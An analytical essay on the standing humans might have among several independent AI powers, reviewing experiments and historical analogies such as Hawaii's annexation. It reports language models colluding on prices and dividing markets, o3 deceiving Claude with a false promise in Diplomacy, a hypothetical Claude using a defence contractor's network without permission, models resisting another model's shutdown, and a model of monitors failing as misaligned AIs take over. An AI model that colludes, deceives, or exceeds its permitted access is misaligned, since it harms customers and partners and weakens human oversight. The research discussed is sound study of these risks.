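For land, energy and materials, the default prediction is that the AI powers would overuse a resource if it stays open to all of them and divide it if they can agree on a border. Humans would keep what they occupy only where entering was too dangerous for every power, or where the powers had jointly banned using the area or its resources and could catch anyone who broke the ban. People whose consent still counted would be more likely to survive, but the AI powers would keep trying to influence them.

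## What experiments on present AI systems show

No experiment can place humans among independent AI powers, because no such powers exist yet. But some features that separate the five positions have rough counterparts that researchers can measure now. They can test whether AI systems prefer what other AIs produce, whether rival systems reach understandings at a third party's expense, what people lose when a weaker AI acts for them, and whether AIs that play states combine against the strongest. (The persuasion experiments did something similar for competition over human consent.)

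All these tests use models that learned from human text and pursue goals people gave them, usually in short games. A model that proposes a cartel may only be imitating businesspeople in its training data. The results are therefore evidence of the tendencies AI powers might start with, but poor evidence of how they would behave after years of independence. Starting tendencies matter most for standing, because either respect or disregard for human property could sustain itself once common.

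### Do models favour what other AIs write?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two texts about the same thing, one written by a human and one by a model. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama, Mixtral and Qwen. The texts were advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. To give both advertisements for a product the same content, GPT-4 reduced the human one to a list of features, and a model wrote the other from that list. The choosing model saw each pair in both orders and had to recommend one product, paper or film.

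Models might choose AI text because it is better. As a check, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing which text an AI had written. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI's text.

| Type of text | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
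| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People and models differed very widely on products, with people mostly preferring the human-written advertisement and models mostly preferring the AI-written one. For films, the difference was small or absent. The human data are the weak part of the study, since only six human assistants judged each type of text, and Laurito and colleagues call those data preliminary. The models tested are also old by now.

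The main result has held up in one re-analysis. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 recorded choices and tested whether each model favoured its own writing over other models' writing. For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8 percent of the time, and chose another model's text over it 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three types of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points.

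Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts often mattered more than their content. In the typical run with position data, order decided about 40 percent of the comparisons. Because the models saw every pair in both orders, this effect pushes the totals towards 50 percent, so it probably hides some of the preference for AI text rather than creating it.

Hiring may be different. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen job applications. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, the models tended to prefer résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or competing models. If that pattern is the more general one, a model would favor itself over humans and other AIs alike. If Żatuchin's is, models would favor AIs over humans, which would be worse for humans among many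 AI powers because all of those powers would share that preference.

Both patterns are only weak evidence about what standing humans would have, though. The models in Laurito's experiments had no information about who had written a text. They responded to style, so a person who has an AI write the advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of that help a "gate tax". The result therefore suggests that people may need an AI to represent them long before any AI denies them rights, which makes it more relevant to the analogy with clients than to the one with unrecognised peoples.

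A proper test of whether a model gives humans and AIs different standing would keep the wording the same, change only whether the model is told its partner is a human or an AI, and compare how readily it cheats each one. Some models have disobeyed instructions to stop people from shutting down another model. That is closer to taking sides than preferring a style of prose is.

### Do rival models agree at a third party's expense?

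When competing sellers reach an understanding to keep prices high, their customers are in much the same position as a country whose neighbours divide it, because both are harmed by an arrangement they had no part in.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulated two firms with similar products. Each firm had its own language model, which set the firm's price in each of 300 periods after seeing both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. The models could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was also an AI.

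Each unit cost 1 to make. Under textbook competition the two firms would charge 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge 1.92. In the first runs, which used GPT-4, prices ended above the competitive level under two prompts. One prompt reminded the model that lower prices sell more, and it led to lower prices than the other, which repeated the emphasis on profit. Under that second prompt, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have.

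In February 2026 Fish and colleagues reran the second of these prompts with GPT-5.2. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79. By the study's demand formula, customers lose about 40 percent of their benefit from the market if both firms charge 1.79 instead of 1.47.

The models in this experiment kept prices high without offering or accepting a deal. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced a model's written plan for the next period with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged 0.039 more on average than it originally had. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. The aim of avoiding a price war therefore helped keep prices high, much as the prospect of a more destructive war made agreement easier in the model of two powers dividing a prize.

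The understanding between the firms was not very stable. When a firm with the profit prompt faced one with the prompt about lower prices, the second firm charged less and earned more. A company that noticed this would have a reason to switch to the lower-price prompt, and its rival might follow. The simulated market is also very simple. No new firm can enter, and customers can't organise or complain to a regulator.

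*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) comes closer to partition. It had models decide how much to produce of several goods, and they divided the market between them. An invented example shows why this can be more profitable than competing. Suppose two firms can both make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If they compete in both goods, each firm makes 4 units of each, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32 in total. If each firm takes one good for itself, it makes 6 units, the price is 6, and it earns 36. Customers then get less of both goods and pay 50% more per unit.

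These models, too, had no instruction to collude and no direct way to talk. That is a reason to doubt that AI powers would need a conference or a treaty to divide something, since each could simply notice where the other was strong. But the study used models from 2024, and such an arrangement lasts only if both firms expect retaliation, because either could gain for a while by entering the other's market.

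Newer models do talk to each other in simulations by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, where each model runs a vending machine business against the others. Andon Labs published three sets of results in 2026:

- In May, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided markets with competitors, though less often than earlier Claude models.
- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a contest in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion; its opponents were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
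- In the summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The summer contest is the most informative because the agreement broke down. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of profit per bottle for a chance to take customers from both competitors.

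These models very easily reached an agreement at their customers' expense, but then could not rely on each other to keep it. This kind of distrust is the main protection for a third party with little influence, and it would disappear if AIs learned to verify each other's promises, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Here it saved customers only one cent, at least at first.

The customers are simulated, and Andon Labs tells the models to do whatever it takes to make money, which invites this behaviour. No people played the same games, so the results can't show that models collude more readily than human managers would. Still, collusion could harm a third party even if AI powers were only as willing to collude as people are.

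### What do people with weaker agents lose?

The best evidence about clients comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude beforehand what they wanted. The agents then traded without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four runs, in which every agent was Opus, determined which goods people exchanged.

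For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

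The people with Haiku did not notice that they were doing worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce. This weakens the case that competition between AI patrons would protect their clients, because people can't leave a weak patron for a better one if they don't know theirs is weak. However, the participants were volunteers from one AI company trading cheap things with colleagues, and people might watch more closely if they were selling a house.

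In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied sales of houses, cars and electronics, but only in simulation. Nine models bargained with each other as buyers and sellers over 50 products, with five budgets for each product. To measure what a weak agent costs, Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one copy. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more. Weak sellers got 9.5 percent less on average, and GPT-3.5 got 14 percent less.

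Zhu and colleagues describe the 9.5 percent as lost earnings, but their figures show a fall in price, so the percentage loss of profit must have been larger. If a seller pays $80 for something that would normally sell for $100, a price cut of 9.5 percent takes away nearly half the profit.

Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison exceeded its buyer's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A patron's incompetence is therefore a risk to its client, as well as its disloyalty.

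A newer study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), however, found that a more capable model does not necessarily get a buyer more when bargaining with suppliers. In tests with three OpenAI models, the most capable, GPT-5.2, kept the buyer's share fairly stable when there was more to divide, while the smaller models shifted the split towards the buyer. More capable agents tended to produce balanced splits. An AI patron could likewise be very strong yet do little to favour its client.

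*Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave people in a trading game access to an AI that could advise them, coach them or make offers for them. When AIs could make the offers, people who chose not to use one gained more on average than those in the same games who did. The AI's proposals were better for both sides together, and people without an AI could simply accept the good ones. (Since people decided for themselves whether to use the AI, the two groups may also have differed in skill.)

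These findings are more compatible than they seem, because in Zhu's experiments each dollar that one side gained came from the other, whereas in *Choose Your Agent* a clever proposal could make both better off. People with a weak agent, or none, may do quite well as long as others can gain from trading with them. They are likely to lose most when they have to divide a fixed resource with others, such as land or a supply of electricity, and that is when clients would most need a patron.

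### Do models that play states balance against the strongest?

Experiments have so far tested this very little, although the whole argument for safety in numbers depends on it.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had groups of models share a common resource, sometimes as equals and sometimes with a dominant member that had privileges in turn order or in how much it could take. Across eleven models, adding a dominant member lowered the survival rate by 64.9 percent on average. This counts against the hope that present models would cooperate as well under a dominant power as they do among equals. The rules gave the weaker members no way to talk, punish anyone or form a coalition, so the result isn't evidence that models fail to balance against a dominant member.

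*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) looks closer to the question because it places a small actor between larger ones. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and Russia in a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. But the prompts described the United States as mainly interested in material power, Denmark as inclined to return favours, Greenland as driven by identity and Russia as a spoiler. A model that plays its role well will act that way, whatever it would do without those instructions. The researchers also stopped before finishing the planned runs, and the games were too short to show whether cooperation lasts.

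A better approach is to change the situation while keeping the players' character fixed. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies features of the situation that matter in theories of international relations and examines the models' private reasoning. It doesn't claim that models behave as states do. It notes that earlier wargames often found models quick to escalate, with large differences between models.

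At least one experiment clearly shows balancing. In June 2025 the media company Every published the results of language models playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe and negotiate in private. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition that stopped it. To get Claude Opus 4 to join, o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then eliminated Claude and won the game.

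One game is only anecdotal evidence, and the models had probably read a great deal about Diplomacy. What happened to Claude is still a fair warning to any weaker member of a coalition. All seven players are great powers, and nobody plays the people who live in the provinces they fight over, a gap the game shares with the old doctrine of the balance of power.

A more useful experiment would add a weak player that the others could divide among themselves. Researchers could run it first with two equally strong players, so that the weak player's support decides who wins, and then with three, so that its support doesn't affect who wins. If models left the weak player alone only in the first game, they would be responding to its weight. If they also left it alone in the second, where dividing it would be profitable and safe, that would be some evidence of standing. Researchers could then tell the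 models that the weak player was human and see whether they still left it alone.

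## Combining the tests and avoiding common mistakes

Often no single analogy fits, because the five tests can give different answers for different people, and even for the same people on different matters. Law has this difficulty with new things. In the United States, Bitcoin is property for tax purposes and a commodity for the regulator of commodity trading. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use this example to warn of an "analogy trap", in which each comparison brings out some features of AI and hides others. The trap is easier to avoid if each analogy answers its own question. One way to do this is to work in the following order:

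1. Name the people, the AI powers and the period.
2. Apply each test to those people, and give each position a probability.
3. Estimate how much rivalry among the AI powers would help or hurt people in each position, compared with a single AI power.
4. Ask what could move those people to another position.

### AIs that companies and governments direct

In December 2026, people still staff the AI companies, armies and courts, so humans have a great deal of influence, but it is very unevenly spread. In Mohseni's model, an AI that can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups pays each group no more than that group would have without a deal. A group that controls something irreplaceable can get much more. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands influence. A country whose workers label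 training data has much less, because AI companies can hire people elsewhere.

While AI remains a tool, the stronger party in Mohseni's model is the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Most of these other people are subjects of governments they can still influence, for instance by voting, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that AI may help those in power more than it helps everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold someone to account.

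Rivalry among AI powers probably helps countries that two of those powers both want as partners, and customers who can switch companies. It does much less for citizens whose own government uses AI against them. For them, independent courts and fair elections matter more than the number of AI companies.

### An AI-run economy in which humans keep legal title

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then pass limited permissions to other AIs. The purpose is to let courts tell which AI did what, but the design also shows how humans might own an economy in which they no longer work.

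These owners' influence would depend on whether they could take the certificate away from one manager and give it to another. If they could, each manager would have something to lose by displeasing them. If they couldn't follow what managers did, or if every available manager would behave the same way, ownership would bring them an income but little control.

They would need that income because their work would be worth less and less. Let *θ* be the share of its output that an AI could still produce without people. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people never leaves them more than 1 − *θ* of the resources. Competition among rival AIs for human partners can raise the human share to that limit. Economic growth partly makes up for the limit. By the model's formula for human welfare, if AI makes resources 20 times as productive when people use them, people need only a twentieth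 of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade could then keep them that well off only until AIs could produce 95 percent of their output without people.

After that, people would depend on their legal titles. Mohseni argues that the law can protect them only if something enforces it, either another AI or a constraint inside the AI that might break the law. Keeping legal title therefore gives people a better start but doesn't remove the need for alignment. Those who own very little would gain least from keeping title, and would depend on whoever collected and shared out the taxes.

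### Independent AIs far abler than people

If AIs no longer needed people, humans would have almost no influence. Mohseni accepts that such AIs might leave people alone if the AIs could get everything they wanted elsewhere. But an AI power could do great harm without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for land and energy. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though people weren't hostile to the animals.

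Rivalry could weaken any concern the AIs had for people. If several AI powers each care a little about humans, what one gives them also satisfies the others, so each has a reason to leave the giving to the others. Mohseni finds that if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one AI power that cares too little can shrink the human share until people are only as well off as they were before AI, or worse off. This counts against the hope that a loyal tenth of a large AI population would be enough.

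*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calls aligning each AI as closely as possible an "absolute prerequisite", but says people would probably also need ways to prevent conflict between AIs. For humans facing independent AIs, the important questions are whether a strong AI power has a lasting commitment to them and whether the other powers have reason to respect that commitment, and knowing how many AI powers there are doesn't answer either question.

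The table gives the most likely positions of four groups in the three cases. These positions can differ within a single country, or even a single family.

| Group | AIs that people direct | AI-run economy with human title | Independent, far abler AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of leading AI companies | Part of an AI power | Clients, if they can still replace AI managers | Clients at best |
| Owners of land and power stations | Subjects with useful property | Small state while AIs honour their titles, unrecognised people afterwards | Contested resource |
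| Citizens who own little | Subjects with votes and jobs | Subjects with votes but few jobs | Subjects of whichever AI power holds the territory |
| Countries without strong AI | Small states or clients | Clients | Contested resource |

### A worked example

Suppose a reader is unsure which position most people would hold in an AI-run economy. The figures below are illustrative. The third column shows how many percentage points rivalry would add to people's chance of being protected, compared with having a single AI power.

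| Test and position | Probability | Change from rivalry | Reason | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: small state | 20% | +30 | Rivals leave people alone while their support matters | +6.00 |
| Two: unrecognised people | 30% | −5 | Rivals' rules mostly settle who gets human property | −1.50 |
| Three: subjects | 25% | 0 | Rivals ignore how a power treats people who can't leave | 0 |
| Four: client | 15% | +15 | A strong and committed patron defends its own people | +2.25 |
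| Five: contested resource | 10% | −10 | Rivals overuse or divide what they want | −1.00 |

The total is +5.75 percentage points. If people had a 40 percent chance of being protected under one AI power, they would have about a 46 percent chance among several.

Suppose the reader decides that AI powers are less likely to treat human rights as binding, and moves 15 percentage points from the small state analogy to the unrecognised people analogy. The total falls to +0.5, so rivalry makes almost no difference. If the reader moves all 20 points, the total is −1.25, and humans would be slightly safer under a single AI power.

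Adding more AI powers has a different effect. Suppose it makes every figure in the third column half as large again. The total of +5.75 rises to about +8.6, but +0.5 rises only to +0.75, and −1.25 falls to about −1.9. The extra powers magnify the effect of rivalry without changing its direction, so the judgment turns on the position more than on the number of AIs. (More powers could also change the position itself, as when humans can tip the balance between two equal AI powers but not among three.)

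The percentages could also stand for shares of humanity. The average would still be +5.75, but a fifth of people would gain 30 points, a tenth would lose 10, and nobody would gain exactly 5.75.

### How Hawaii's position changed

A judgment like this can also go out of date. On 28 November 1843 Britain and France recognised Hawaii as an independent state and promised never to take possession of the islands, directly or as a protectorate. The New-Zealander's *The French in the Sandwich Islands* reprinted the declaration in 1849. The United States did not sign it, but President Tyler had already warned other powers not to take Hawaii. Each of the three wanted to keep the others out, and Hawaii was safe as a small state.

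But Britain and France had promised only restraint, not help. In 1851 the Hawaiian government, frightened by new French threats, asked Britain for protection. The British consul-general reluctantly replied that the declaration prevented Britain from accepting a protectorate, so Hawaii turned to the United States.

Hawaii then moved closer to being a client as trade tied it to that one power. According to *The Failed Annexation of Hawaii*, an 1875 treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free, and King Kalākaua promised not to lease or cede a port to any other country. In 1887 armed settlers forced the king to accept a constitution that gave foreign residents more power, and later that year the United States gained the exclusive right to use Pearl Harbor. Britain and France proposed that the three powers jointly guarantee Hawaiian independence, but the United States refused.

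After the coup of 1893, Queen Liliʻuokalani asked Queen Victoria for help. Victoria sent good wishes and commended her "to the protection of the Almighty", as Andrade (1990) recounts in *Great Britain and the Hawaiian Revolution and Republic, 1893-1898*. When Liliʻuokalani's envoy reached London the following year, the Foreign Office refused to see him and said that Britain would not interfere in Hawaii's internal politics. Foreign governments now treated Hawaiians as subjects of the people who had overthrown their queen.

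The rivals of the United States did little to stop it from annexing Hawaii. In 1897 the German ambassador suggested that Britain and Germany ask for a share in running the islands, or for an American withdrawal from Samoa in exchange. Britain declined, and Germany dropped its protest. Japan, which had about 25,000 citizens in Hawaii, objected more strongly. But *The United States Becomes a Colonial Empire* recounts that Japan withdrew its objection in December 1897 and accepted $75,000 for emigrants whom Hawaii had detained and sent home. American supporters of annexation cited fear of Japan as a reason to take the islands first.

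Native Hawaiians came closer to stopping it. In the autumn of 1897, 21,269 of them signed a petition against annexation, more than half of the roughly 39,000 counted in a census. According to the National Archives' *Joint Resolution to Provide for Annexing the Hawaiian Islands*, the annexation treaty failed because only 46 senators supported it, short of the two thirds it needed. Then the United States went to war with Spain, partly in the Philippines, which made a mid-Pacific naval base seem much more valuable. In July 1898 Congress annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

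Britain and France had both kept their promises not to take the islands, but Hawaii's trade, its government and the value of its harbour had changed. Germany and Japan had joined the original three powers with a serious interest in the Pacific, but this did not save Hawaii. Andrade considers the outcome practically certain from 1875 on. That seems too strong, because two annexation treaties failed before Congress annexed the islands, but each step did make the next one easier.

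### Four mistakes and how to notice them

People who assume that a position is permanent often leave out what would end it. They say that humans own the power stations, or that AI companies need human engineers, without asking how long this will last. Anyone who had relied on the declaration of 1843 would have been right about Hawaii, but only for half a century. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people, as well as how capable the systems are. A steady fall in that dependence would be a warning even if every AI was still obeying the law.

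Choosing a historical case to suit the conclusion is just as easy. An optimist can cite Belgium, whose neutrality five powers guaranteed in 1839 and which Britain went to war to defend in 1914. A pessimist can cite Hawaii. The usual sign of this mistake is an outcome without its cause. Britain had long wanted to keep other great powers away from the Belgian coast, which is close to England, and it had no comparable interest in Hawaii. A fair writer would also look for cases where an outsider was in danger itself but the weak party still lost. (Even Belgium spent four years mostly under German occupation.)

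Another mistake is to count AIs as separate powers when they would act as one. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The eighteen Claudes might be one actor or eighteen, and they might work more closely with another company's model than with one another. We therefore can't count AI powers by counting products or companies. It is better to ask whether each AI would lose anything if another grew stronger, and whether it would do something about it. Three equal AI powers don't balance one another if two of them would always act together, because those two dominate the third.

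A-corps might make AI powers easier to count. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI manager to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might take the company's money and computing power. Each company would come to behave like a single agent. But two companies with separate bank accounts could still have managers with the same goals.

AIs can fail together even if they never cooperate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let other software call a model. Because thousands of businesses rely on the same three suppliers, they provide fewer independent checks on AI than there are businesses.

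The last mistake is to overlook that humans design the AIs and write the first rules they live under, which has no parallel in the historical cases. The Poles had no part in forming the aims of Frederick II of Prussia, nor did the Cherokee in forming Andrew Jackson's. Developers can train an AI, test it and withdraw it before it has any power. Pessimists make this mistake when they treat AI powers as conquerors who arrive with fixed aims. Optimists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI will want whatever its designers intended.

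*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) explains why designing an AI gives developers limited control over it. An elevator is safe because its parts keep it from moving dangerously. Engineers write a language model's training procedure and instructions, but not the concepts and rules it forms internally, and the model has to interpret any safety instruction it receives. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can specify exactly what an AI will do, but their influence can still be large. For example, people turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals would breed, without writing any genes.

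Mohseni also compares developers' choices to domestication, and calculates when those choices would be enough to keep AIs aligned. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10 percent of their resources and misaligned AIs leave them nothing. Monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 15 percent of the resources of those they catch. The average penalty is 7.5 percent, which is less than the 10 percent aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs grow faster and spread. If the monitors take 30 percent, the average penalty is 15 percent and misaligned AIs die out.

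But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too and won't catch anyone. Once a third of the AIs are misaligned, the average penalty falls to 10 percent, and beyond that misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch and, while humans can still stop the move to more independent systems, making binding commitments about how AIs will treat people.

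Only a few people design the strongest AIs, and they do not represent everyone. They could train AI powers to treat harm to any human as a reason to intervene, which would supply the premise missing from the argument for safety in numbers. They could also train the AIs to protect only one company's owners or one country's citizens, leaving everyone else no better off than if strangers had designed the AIs.
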